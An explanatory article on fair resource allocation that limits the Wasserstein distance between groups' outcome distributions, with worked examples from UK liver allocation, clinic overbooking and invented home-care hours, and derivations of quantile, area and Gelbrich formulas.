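# Fair Resource Allocation with Limits on the Wasserstein Distance between Groups' Outcomes

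## Allocation problems, groups and outcome distributions

Fair resource allocation is the problem of dividing a scarce good, such as donor organs, hours of home care or public housing, when both the total benefit and who receives it matter. It is studied mainly in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions under constraints, and draws on economics, moral philosophy and machine learning. Much of the recent work compares groups defined by race, sex, age or place of residence. One approach compares the distribution of outcomes within each group and limits the Wasserstein distance between these distributions, which is the smallest average change in outcomes needed to turn one distribution into the other.

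Donor liver allocation in the United Kingdom shows how maximizing total benefit can affect groups differently. Since 2018, a national scheme has ranked most adult patients by transplant benefit, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. A statistical model predicts the patient's survival curves on the waiting list and after surgery, and the score is the area between the two curves over five years. The model uses 21 facts about the recipient, including age, and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *national liver offering roadshow presentation*. Except in urgent and special cases, the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

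The scheme has met its own aims. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. But the score also tends to rise with age. The model predicts similar survival after a transplant for older and younger patients, at least within the five-year window, but it predicts that older patients will die much sooner without one, so their predicted gain is larger. The score ignores survival after year five, which leaves out the decades that a younger recipient might go on to live. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) called for a review of the age weighting and for quality of life to be considered in the decision. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that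 by December 2025 an official review of the scheme was complete and about to be implemented.

### The allocation problem

In general form, a decision-maker chooses an allocation x from a feasible set X. The allocation may be a list of amounts, one for each person, or a single design that everybody shares, such as the site of a clinic. X holds the options that respect the constraints, of which the most common is a budget. If there are m people and bᵢ(x) is the benefit that person i draws from x, the problem is:

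maximise (1/m) Σ bᵢ(x) over all x in X

Dividing by m turns the total into an average and doesn't change which allocation is best. Often the aim is instead to keep cost low when some quantities, such as demand, are uncertain. The problem is then to minimise E[Q(x, ξ)] over all x in X, where ξ is the uncertain quantities, Q(x, ξ) is the cost that results from x and ξ, and E is the average over the possible values of ξ, weighted by their probability. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie, 2024) starts from this second version.

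Medical appointment scheduling is a cost-minimisation problem. Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so many overbook. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual system, in which a prediction model estimates each patient's chance of attending and an optimiser builds the schedule with the lowest cost, measured as a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime. The lowest-cost schedule puts the patients most likely to miss their appointments into or right after the double-booked slots. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large American clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate, and a state-of-the-art scheduler made them wait about 30% longer than other patients. The predictions were accurate, and the optimiser worked as designed. When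 the researchers changed the objective to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, the gap disappeared and the schedule's cost stayed about the same.

Race in the clinic and age in the liver scheme are sensitive attributes: characteristics that divide people into the groups under comparison. Once the population divides, so does the average. If a share p of the population belongs to group A and the rest to group B, then:

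average over everyone = p × (average in A) + (1 − p) × (average in B)

Ye and colleagues point out that an optimal decision may treat a minority unfairly because the larger group has more weight. Suppose that 90 people belong to group A and 10 to group B, and a council must place one clinic. A site in A's neighbourhood gives each member of A a benefit of 6 and each member of B a benefit of 1. A site halfway between the groups gives everybody 5. The first site has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, although each member of B loses four units so that each member of A can gain one. If the groups were equal in size, the first site's average would drop to 3.5, well below the halfway site's 5. The first site has the higher average only when A makes up more than 80% of the population.

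The objective still gives each person the same weight, 1/m, and if the council could give every resident a separate amount, belonging to a small group would do no harm in itself. Group size matters when people share one decision, as with the clinic, or one set of rules. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines the rules that public agencies use to rank people for scarce goods. It reports that the gaps between subgroups became highly sensitive to each subgroup's share of the population, though weighted ranking schemes could soften the effect.

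A group can also lose out because its members gain less from each unit or cost more to reach. When benefit is proportional to the amount received and the budget is the only constraint, giving everything to the person with the highest benefit per pound spent produces the largest total benefit. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) describe a milder case, in which an advantaged group contains more of the high-benefit recipients and a policy that maximises total benefit under-serves the disadvantaged group. In disaster relief and similar work, the cause may simply be convenience. In *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that the easiest requests to serve tend to come from people with better infrastructure, information or flexibility.

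### Resources and outcomes

A liver is a resource, and the years of life it adds are an outcome. In Wang and Chen's notation, a person who receives an amount d and gains r from each unit has a benefit of r × d. Suppose two patients each receive 4 hours of care, and each hour gives the first patient 3 units of benefit and the second patient 1. Their resources are equal, but their benefits are 12 and 4. Equalising resources will usually make benefits unequal, and vice versa.

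Most of the literature on fair division has focused on the resources being allocated. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, argue that this ignores where people start, and they judge fairness by a person's initial position plus whatever the allocation adds to it. Their practical example is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week to keep them engaged. ARMMAN aims to equalise engagement across demographic groups after the calls, rather than to allocate calls in proportion to group size, so it prioritises mothers who start with low engagement, often from marginalised communities.

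The outcome does not have to appear in the objective either. Ye and colleagues separate the cost function Q from a function f(x, ξ) that gives each individual's outcome, and they apply the fairness comparison only to f. At the overbooked clinic, Q would be the weighted sum of waiting, idle time and overtime, and f would be the patient's waiting time alone.

The choice of f can determine whether groups appear to converge or diverge. After the liver scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, while death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages. A regulator would therefore see the age groups diverge when comparing transplants received, but converge when comparing waiting-list deaths. In practice, benefits also often have to be predicted before anyone receives anything. Wang and Chen note that if a model underestimates the benefits of a disadvantaged group, a policy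 that equalises predicted benefits may give that group more than its true benefits justify.

### Describing a group's outcomes

In an invented example of home care, the four people in group A receive 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours a week, and the four in group B receive 4, 5, 5 and 6. The outcome is the number of hours a person receives, and both groups average 5.

The cumulative distribution function of a group gives, for any threshold t, the share of the group whose outcome is t or less. Let F be this function for group A and G the function for group B. Two of A's four members receive 5 hours or less, so F(5) = 0.5. Three of B's four members receive 5 hours or less, so G(5) = 0.75.

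| Threshold t (hours) | F(t), group A | G(t), group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Between these thresholds both functions stay flat, and they jump only at hours that somebody actually receives.

The quantile function F⁻¹ reverses F: it takes a rank y between 0 and 1, counted from the worst off, and gives the outcome at that rank. Formally, F⁻¹(y) is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least y. At y = 0.5, the outcome is 4 hours for group A, because its F first reaches 0.5 at t = 4, and 5 hours for group B.

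| Rank y | F⁻¹(y), group A | G⁻¹(y), group B |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 4 | 5 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 6 | 5 |
| above 0.75, up to 1 | 8 | 6 |

Each column averages to 5, the group's mean, but the worst-off quarter of A gets half as much care as the worst-off quarter of B, and the best-off quarter of A gets a third more than the best-off quarter of B. Because ranks are shares of a group and not head counts, the same table could compare a group of 90 with a group of 10. Each group's distribution has a total weight of one, so a minority counts as much as the majority in this comparison, although it counts for less in the population average. Some models use the same two functions for a single community, with possible scenarios in place of people.

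### Older measures of fairness

Operations researchers had measures of fairness long before they compared distributions between groups. Max-min fairness maximises the benefit of the worst-off person. Proportional fairness maximises the product of everyone's benefits or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms. Alpha fairness generalises both by maximising Σ uᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α), where uᵢ is person i's benefit, or the sum of logarithms when α = 1. It maximises total benefit at α = 0 and approaches max-min fairness as α grows without limit. Suppose two people share 12 hours of care, and each hour is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second. Total benefit is highest when the first person gets all 12 hours, for benefits of 24 and 0. Proportional fairness gives each person 6 hours, for benefits of 12 and 6 and a total of 18. Max-min fairness gives them 4 and 8 hours, for benefits of 8 each and a total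 of 16.

Other measures describe inequality in a finished allocation. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two people's outcomes, with the people picked at random, divided by the mean. For the eight people in the care example it is about 0.18. Measures of the whole population, such as the Gini coefficient and the minimum, don't depend on who belongs to which group. If group A consisted of the people with 2, 4, 4 and 5 hours and group B of those with 5, 6, 6 and 8, the group averages would be 3.75 and 6.25, but the Gini coefficient would still be about 0.18 and the minimum would still be 2 hours.

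One repair is to treat each group as a single person. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) adapts max-min and proportional fairness in this way, with one utility function for each demographic group. The revised objective of Samorani and colleagues is max-min fairness between racial groups. Wang and Chen apply alpha fairness twice, first within each group and then across the groups' scores. At α = 1 and α = 2, their version coincides with ordinary alpha fairness over individuals, so the group boundaries do not affect the allocation. All of these methods represent each group by a single number, and groups with different spreads of outcomes can have the same number.

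### Convexity, whole numbers and hardness

A computer can find the best allocation more easily if the problem is convex. A minimisation problem is convex if any weighted average of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and its objective value is never more than the same weighted average of their objective values. An allocation that no small change can improve is then the best one overall, so a solver can keep making small improvements without getting stuck at an allocation that is only locally best. Wang and Chen's allocation problem is convex in the equivalent sense for maximisation, where the objective value of the average is never less, and off-the-shelf software handles it directly.

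An integer variable can take only whole-number values. Allocating ventilators or housing units requires such variables, as Averbakh and colleagues stress, because when two groups compete for one unit, one of them gets all of it. Integer variables make the set of feasible allocations nonconvex. For example, a single ventilator can go to group A or group B, but the midpoint of those two allocations gives each group half a ventilator, which is not feasible.

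A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and no fast method is known for any NP-hard problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so solvers can still handle many instances that come up in practice.

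Fairness requirements can make an easy allocation problem NP-hard. When everyone starts from the same position, taking turns to pick indivisible goods always produces a division in which nobody envies another person's bundle once one item is removed from it. Boehmer and Kreisel show that with unequal starting positions such a division may not exist, even for two people and four identical items, and that deciding whether it exists is NP-hard. Ye and colleagues prove that minimizing the Wasserstein distance between groups' outcomes is also NP-hard in general, even when every amount is divisible, every outcome is a linear function of the allocation and the decision-maker places no limit on the loss of efficiency.

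## How the Wasserstein distance compares two groups

The Wasserstein distance grew out of a problem posed in 1781 by the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) write Monge's plan as a rule that gives each spot in the pile one destination in the ditch, and they measure the effort by the average distance the sand travels. Such a rule doesn't always exist. For example, if all the sand lies at 0 and the ditch needs half of it at −1 and half at 1, the sand from that one spot must go to two destinations. In 1942, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed this limitation by allowing sand from one spot to go to several places.

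The Wasserstein distance compares two groups by treating the members of group A as the pile and the members of group B as the ditch. Each person's location is their outcome, and each person in a group of m has weight 1/m, so each group's total weight is one. A Kantorovich plan is then a table, called a coupling, with a row for each member of group A and a column for each member of group B. Each entry is the amount of weight the plan matches between the row's person and the column's person, and each row or column must add up to the weight of the person it represents.

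The Wasserstein distance of order q is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

Wq = minimum over all couplings of (average of |x − y|^q)^(1/q)

Here x and y are the outcomes of a matched pair, and the average weights each pair by its entry in the table. The order q can be any number 1 or greater. A larger q gives larger gaps more influence, and taking the qth root at the end returns the result to the outcome's unit.

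In the home care example, group A receives 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours a week and group B receives 4, 5, 5 and 6. Three of the possible couplings have these costs:

| Coupling | Average gap (hours) | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest with lowest, and so on up | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone in A spread evenly over everyone in B | 2 | 5.5 |
| Lowest with highest, and so on | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The movement is hypothetical. Calculating the distance doesn't require anyone to give up hours, and the two people in a matched pair need not have any connection to each other.

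*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea of the Wasserstein distance to several people besides Kantorovich, including the statistician Corrado Gini, after whom the Gini coefficient is named, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who defined a distance between probability distributions through couplings in 1957. The distance was later named after Leonid Vasershtein, who used it in 1969 and whose surname is also spelled "Wasserstein".

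### Pairing by rank

Two groups of four allow 24 one-to-one pairings, but two groups of twenty allow more than 10¹⁸, too many for a computer to try. When outcomes lie on a line, this search is unnecessary, because matching the worst-off member of one group with the worst-off member of the other, and continuing upwards, always gives an optimal plan. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) proves this by removing crossings.

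Take two members of A with outcomes a ≤ b and two members of B with outcomes c ≤ d. The plan has a crossing if it matches a with d and b with c. Exchanging the partners replaces the differences a − d and b − c with a − c and b − d. The new differences have the same sum as the old ones, and both lie between them. Now let h be a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. Moving two numbers closer together while keeping their sum fixed can't raise the total of h, so:

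h(a − c) + h(b − d) ≤ h(a − d) + h(b − c)

For every q ≥ 1, |x − y|^q is a convex function of x − y, so the exchange never increases the plan's total |x − y|^q. Each exchange leaves fewer crossings, and once none remain, the plan pairs everyone by rank. The argument also covers plans that split a person between several partners, because dividing each person's weight into enough equal parts turns such a plan into a one-to-one pairing of the parts.

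Suppose a plan matches the person with 2 hours to someone with 6, and the person with 8 hours to someone with 4. The gaps are 4 and 4, and swapping partners reduces them to 2 and 2. When q = 1, some crossed matches are no worse than pairing by rank. For example, matching 2 with 5 and 4 with 4 gives gaps of 3 and 0, and swapping partners gives gaps of 2 and 1, which have the same total. When q = 2, the crossed match is worse because its squared gaps add up to 9 rather than 5. Pairing by rank is therefore one of possibly many best plans when q = 1, and the only one for larger finite q, apart from ties. Ye and colleagues call outcomes paired by rank comonotonic.

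### The quantile formula and the area formula

Once sorting has fixed the pairs, the distance is a simple average. If both groups have n members, with sorted outcomes a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, then:

Wq = ((1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|^q)^(1/q)

The quantile functions F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ are flat over each stretch of ranks of length 1/n, where their values are aᵢ and bᵢ. The sum is therefore an area under a curve, which gives a formula that no longer depends on the number of people:

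Wq = (∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(y) − G⁻¹(y)|^q dy)^(1/q)

In the care example, the gaps from the bottom quarter to the top quarter are 2, 1, 1 and 2 hours, so:

W1 = (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5

W2 = √((4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

Gini had already used this rank-by-rank average, with q = 1 and q = 2, as an index of how dissimilar two lists of equal length are. Fréchet's 1957 paper, which Wu translates, shows that the index agrees with Fréchet's own distance between distributions.

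For q = 1 there is also a formula in terms of the cumulative distribution functions:

W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

The right-hand side is the area between the two graphs. Wu gives a proof that starts from a single pair. The gap |x − y| is the length of the range of thresholds t that separate the two outcomes, with one at or below t and the other above it. At each threshold, a share F(t) of group A and a share G(t) of group B are at or below t. If these shares differ, some people at or below t must have partners above it, so the separated pairs in any coupling have a total weight of at least |F(t) − G(t)|. Adding up over all thresholds shows that every coupling's average gap is at least the area between the graphs. Pairing by rank achieves this minimum because, at every threshold, it matches people at or below t in one group with people at or below t in the other until the smaller share runs out,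 which leaves separated pairs with a total weight of exactly |F(t) − G(t)|.

In the care example the area consists of four rectangles:

| Thresholds (hours) | Width | Height, \|F − G\| | Area | Matching move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 → 4 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 → 5 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 → 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 8 → 6 |

The areas again add up to 1.5. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025), which describes code for a widely used Python library, also explains the formula using one rectangle for each move.

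### Groups of unequal size

Real groups rarely have the same number of members, so some people need more than one partner. Ye and colleagues handle this by dividing the ranks from 0 to 1 into strips, with cuts at every multiple of 1/m for each group, where m is that group's size. Both quantile functions are constant on each strip, so the integral becomes a sum of the gaps between them, each raised to the power q and multiplied by the width of its strip.

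Suppose one group has two people, with 3 and 7 hours, and the other has three, with 4, 5 and 6 hours. The cuts fall at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3:

| Ranks | Width | Group of two | Group of three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

W1 is 4/3, or about 1.33 hours, and W2 is √2, or about 1.41. The person with 5 hours occupies both middle strips, so half of their weight goes to the person with 3 hours and half to the person with 7. Listing each member of the smaller group three times and each member of the larger group twice gives the same distances, since both lists then have six entries. With groups of 90 and 10, each member of the small group is matched with nine members of the large group. The number of strips is always less than the sum of the two group sizes, so unequal sizes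 add little computation.

### What the distance means, and how to choose q

A W1 of 1.5 hours means that people at the same rank in the two groups differ by 1.5 hours a week on average. This is also the smallest average change per person that would give group A the same distribution as group B. The distance counts differences equally, whichever group receives more. The lower half of group A receives less than the lower half of group B and the upper half receives more, and both differences increase the distance.

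A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which Wu also presents, gives W1 another meaning. W1 is the largest possible difference between the groups' average scores, for any score that changes by at most one point for each extra hour of care. For example, the number of hours by which a person falls short of 5 averages 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, a difference of 0.75. The distance from 5 hours in either direction averages 2 in A and 0.5 in B. This difference of 1.5 equals W1, so no other score of this kind can separate the groups further. Keeping W1 small therefore also keeps the groups close on many measures that the decision-maker did not check, as long as those measures don't change abruptly with the outcome.

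W2 is also in hours, but it is the root-mean-square gap across ranks, so one 2-hour gap adds as much to the sum of squares as four 1-hour gaps. As q goes to infinity, Wq approaches W∞, the largest gap at any rank, which is 2 hours in the care example. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) studies orders 1, 2 and infinity.

W1, W2 and W∞ differ most when a few people account for most of the disparity. If a share s of the ranks has a gap of g and the other ranks have none, then Wq = g × s^(1/q). For a gap of 10 hours at 1% of ranks, W1 is 0.1, W2 is 1 and W∞ is 10. A gap of 0.1 hours at every rank has the same W1, but its W2 and W∞ are only 0.1. W1 is therefore a reasonable choice when the total disparity matters and its concentration doesn't. W2 suits cases in which a large gap does more harm than several small ones of the same total. A limit on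 W∞ caps the gap at every rank, but a single unusual person can determine the value of W∞.

The order also affects which gaps a limit on the distance will reduce. Wang and colleagues work this out for two groups' predictions when the aim is to meet the limit with the smallest squared change. A limit on W1 takes the same amount off every gap and removes those smaller than that amount. A limit on W2 shrinks all gaps by the same percentage, and a limit on W∞ cuts the gaps that exceed the limit and leaves the others alone. The same calculation for the care hours, with each distance cut to half its original value, gives:

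| Limit | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W1 at most 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| W2 at most 0.79 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| W∞ at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three, the W1 limit leaves the largest gap for the people at the bottom, although it nearly closes the gaps in the middle. Another objective could produce a different pattern, but this example is a reason to be careful with W1 when the worst-off ranks are the main concern.

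The choice of q can determine whether an allocation meets a limit. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes that Wq never falls as q rises. In the care example, it is 1.5 hours at q = 1, 1.58 at q = 2 and 2 at q = ∞, so the allocation would meet a limit of 1.6 hours at the first two orders but not at the third. The same paper notes that W1 depends on the scale of the outcome. In minutes, the distance is 90 instead of 1.5. Replacing hours with their logarithms would also change the relative size of the gaps, because the step from 2 to 4 hours would then count as much as the step from 4 to 8.

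### Lower bounds from means and standard deviations

The mean gap never exceeds the Wasserstein distance of any order. Ye and colleagues call this the Jensen bound, after the inequality that proves it. In any coupling, the average of x is the mean of group A, μ_A, and the average of y is the mean of group B, μ_B. Therefore:

|μ_A − μ_B| = |average of (x − y)| ≤ average of |x − y| ≤ (average of |x − y|^q)^(1/q)

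The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel before the absolute value is taken, but not after. The second is Jensen's inequality for the convex function z^q. Since the chain holds for every coupling, it holds for the optimal coupling, for which the last term equals Wq.

In the care example both means are 5, so the bound is 0 while W1 is 1.5. A's deficit in the lower half equals its surplus in the upper half, so the two cancel when the means are compared. If group A had 2, 4, 4 and 5 hours and group B had 5, 6, 6 and 8, the gaps would be 3, 2, 2 and 3, all in B's favour, and W1 would equal the mean gap of 2.5. In general, W1 equals the mean gap when one group is at least as well off as the other at every rank. A Wasserstein distance of higher finite order equals the mean gap only when the gap is the same at every rank.

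For W2, a stronger bound adds the difference in spread:

W2² ≥ (μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)²

Here σ_A and σ_B are the groups' standard deviations. This is the one-dimensional form of the Gelbrich bound, named after a 1990 paper by Matthias Gelbrich, although Fréchet's paper of 1957 already contains the identity behind it. For any coupling in which the matched outcomes have correlation r:

average of (x − y)² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B

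The coupling affects only the correlation r. Since r is at most 1, setting r = 1 in the identity gives the bound. Pairing by rank makes r as large as the two distributions allow.

In the care example the variances are 5 and 0.5, so the standard deviations are about 2.24 and 0.71. The means are equal, so the bound is the squared difference of the standard deviations, about 2.34, while the true W2² is 2.5. The bound is too low by 2σ_Aσ_B(1 − r), or about 0.16, because the correlation r between outcomes paired by rank is about 0.95 rather than 1.

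The bound is exact when rank pairing gives a correlation of 1, which happens when a rising straight line turns one group's outcomes into the other's. Group B would meet this condition if its members received 4, 4⅔, 5⅓ and 6 hours, since each would be a third as far from 5 hours as the matching member of A. Two normal distributions also meet it, as do two uniform ones. The bound is also exact when everybody in one group has the same outcome, because the term with r disappears. Ye and colleagues prove that, as the groups grow, the bound becomes exact if linear rescaling of the outcomes gives both groups the same limiting distribution.

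When the distributions' shapes differ, the Gelbrich bound can be far below the Wasserstein distance. Suppose one group receives 3, 3, 3 and 7 hours and another receives 1, 5, 5 and 5. Both have a mean of 4 and a variance of 3, so the bound is zero. But the gap is 2 hours at every rank, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 for every q.

### Outcomes with several dimensions

The sorting above relies on a single number for each person. Suppose each person receives both nursing and household help. In group A, one member gets 2 hours of each and the other gets 8 hours of each. In group B, one gets 2 hours of nursing and 8 of household help, and the other gets the reverse. Sorting the hours for each service separately makes the groups look identical, because every list contains 2 and 8. Yet one member of A gets 4 hours in total, while both members of B get 10. Coupling whole people reveals the difference,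 since every possible match changes exactly one service by 6 hours, so W1 is 6.

When each person's outcome is a list of numbers, the definition of Wq still applies, with a distance between lists in place of |x − y|. The decision-maker has to choose that distance, including how many hours of household help count as much as one hour of nursing. The calculation also becomes much slower, because people can no longer be sorted in a single order. According to *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019), sorting n people takes about n log n steps, while solving a general transport problem takes about n³ log n.

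The Gelbrich bound also holds in several dimensions, where matrices of variances and covariances replace the standard deviations. According to *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (2026), the bound is exact for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, as long as both groups have the same density profile from the centre outwards. If the profiles differ, no general closed formula for W2 is known.

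## Fairness as a limit on the distance between groups

An allocation meets the fairness limit if every two groups' outcome distributions lie within a Wasserstein distance of δ of each other:

Wq(F_a, F_b) ≤ δ for every pair of groups a and b

Here F_a is the distribution of outcomes that the allocation produces in group a. The home care groups have a W1 of 1.5 hours, so they meet a limit of 2 hours but not a limit of 1 hour. Wang and colleagues impose this form of limit on a statistical model's predictions. Ye and colleagues instead minimize the largest distance while capping the loss of efficiency.

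### The largest distance over all pairs

With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the limit holds for all of them exactly when it holds for the pair furthest apart. A limit on the average distance could miss a badly treated group. Suppose nine groups have identical outcomes and everyone in a tenth gets 9 hours less than the person at the same rank in the other groups. Nine of the 45 pairs are 9 hours apart and the rest are at zero, so the average distance is only 1.8 hours. Wang and colleagues contrast their limit with earlier work that uses this average, and with work that measures improvement relative to the original unfairness. A rule that halves the original gap, for example, allows groups that start 10 hours apart to stay 5 hours apart, whereas δ is the same however far apart the groups start.

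Checking only neighbouring groups isn't enough. If everyone in A receives 4 hours, everyone in B 5 and everyone in C 6, then A and B meet a limit of 1 hour, as do B and C, but A and C are 2 hours apart. Comparing each group with the whole population has a different drawback. Unlike a limit on pairs, it makes the allowed distance between groups depend on their sizes. With two groups, the W1 between A and the population is the W1 between A and B multiplied by B's share of the population. If no group may be more than 1 hour from the population, two groups of equal size can be 2 hours apart, but groups of 90 and 10 can be only about 1.1 hours apart.

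### Reading δ in the outcome's own units

Both δ and the distance are in the outcome's unit, so a W1 limit of 1 hour caps the average gap across ranks at 1 hour. Ye and colleagues minimise the distance raised to the power q. For q = 2, this quantity is in squared hours, and its square root gives the distance in hours.

The limit also bounds the share of ranks that can have a large gap. If a share s of the ranks has a gap of at least g, those ranks alone make Wq at least g × s^(1/q). Under the limit, s can therefore be at most (δ/g)^q. With δ at 1 hour, gaps of 5 hours or more can affect at most 20% of ranks under W1, 4% under W2 and none under W∞. To guarantee that gaps of 4 hours or more affect at most 5% of ranks, a decision-maker can set δ at 0.2 hours for W1 or about 0.89 hours for W2.

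Because δ is an absolute amount, how strict it is depends on how much there is to share. A limit of 1 hour is a fifth of the average when people receive an average of 5 hours a week, and a fiftieth when they receive 50. If a budget cut means nobody can receive more than 1 hour, every allocation meets that limit, including one that gives a whole group nothing.

### Zero distance and demographic parity

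Setting δ = 0 requires the same distribution of outcomes in every group, whatever the order q. This is demographic parity, although some papers use the name for a weaker requirement. For example, *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* requires only that the average probability of receiving the resource be equal across groups. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses the term "strong demographic parity" when the outcome is statistically independent of the group, which holds if and only if W2 is zero. The home care groups have equal averages but do not satisfy strong demographic parity.

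The difference matters when the outcome is a score and somebody later applies a cut-off to it. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at others. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one group and 3, 4, 6 and 7 in another. A cut-off of 5 selects half of each group, but a cut-off of 7.5 selects a quarter of the first and nobody from the second. By the area formula, W1 is the gap in selection rates added up over all cut-offs. Here it is 0.5, so if scores run from 0 to 10, a cut-off picked at random produces an average gap of 5 percentage points. If W1 is zero, the selection rates are equal at every cut-off.

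In a finite population, δ = 0 can be stricter than intended. In a group of 10, the share of people with a given outcome is a whole number of tenths, and in a group of 91 it is a whole number of ninety-firsts. The only shares both groups can have are 0 and 1, so all 101 people must have the same outcome for the distance to be zero. If 5 of the 10 and 45 of the 91 receive nothing and everyone else receives 8 hours a week, W1 is about 0.04 hours, or less than three minutes. A very small positive δ would allow this allocation.

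### Yes-or-no outcomes

Sometimes the outcome is simply whether a person receives the good, recorded as 1 or 0. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of the two groups that receive it. Each quantile function is 0 up to some rank and 1 above it, so the functions differ by exactly 1 over a stretch of ranks of length |p_A − p_B|, and they agree everywhere else. Therefore:

Wq = |p_A − p_B|^(1/q)

W1 is the difference in acceptance rates, and the higher orders express the same difference on another scale. Ye and colleagues conclude that their measure is equivalent to demographic parity in this case, so the Wasserstein distance adds no information. The scale still affects the choice of δ, because a limit of 0.1 allows a difference of 10 percentage points under W1 but only 1 point under W2. Under W∞, any δ below 1 requires equal rates.

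Other rules compare the rates by their ratio. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the four-fifths rule for hiring in the United States, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Rates of 50% and 41% pass this rule, but they differ by 9 percentage points and so fail a W1 limit of 0.05. Rates of 5% and 0% meet that limit even though nobody in one group is selected, which the four-fifths rule would not allow. For very scarce goods, δ therefore has to be small compared with the overall acceptance rate.

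### Distributions over people and over scenarios

Ye and colleagues treat each member of a group as equally likely to be drawn, so the group's distribution describes how outcomes vary from person to person. *Distributionally Fair Bilevel Optimization* (He, Basciftci and Lin, 2026) uses the same distance, but its distributions describe how one community's outcome varies with random factors such as demand.

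In one of their models, a planner decides how much capacity to keep at several production sites before demand is known. A separate decision-maker then ships the goods at the lowest cost, ignoring fairness. A community's outcome in each scenario is its unmet demand, averaged over its customers. Electricity shortages have a similar structure. A grid operator orders cuts, local utilities choose whom to disconnect, and the outcome could be the length of a community's outage.

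He and colleagues compare whole distributions because communities with similar expected outcomes can face different risks of severe failure. Suppose one community is short by 2 units in every scenario, while another has no shortfall in 90% of scenarios and a shortfall of 20 units in the other 10%. Both have an expected shortfall of 2 units, but the W2 distance between their shortfall distributions is 6.

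An allocation can count as fair under one kind of distribution and unfair under the other. In the table below, a community has two members and there are two equally likely days.

| Pattern | Members' outcomes, day 1 | Members' outcomes, day 2 | Each member's average over days | Each day's average over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member always gets everything | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
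| The members take turns | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both receive the same every day | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both receive everything on day 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |

Suppose a second community always gives both its members 5. Comparing members' averages gives a distance of 5 from the community where one member always gets everything, and zero from the other three. Comparing daily averages, as in the capacity model, gives a nonzero distance only for the community that receives everything on day 1. Pooling all four outcomes would give a nonzero distance for every departure from equal daily shares, but the distance would be the same whether one member is always left out or the members take turns.

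### Equal groups with unequal members

Suppose that in both group A and group B, half the people receive 10 hours of care and half receive none. The distance between the groups is zero for every q, so the allocation meets any fairness limit. If everyone in A received 5 hours and everyone in B received 6, the allocation would fail a limit of half an hour, even though everyone would receive care and no two people's hours would differ by more than one.

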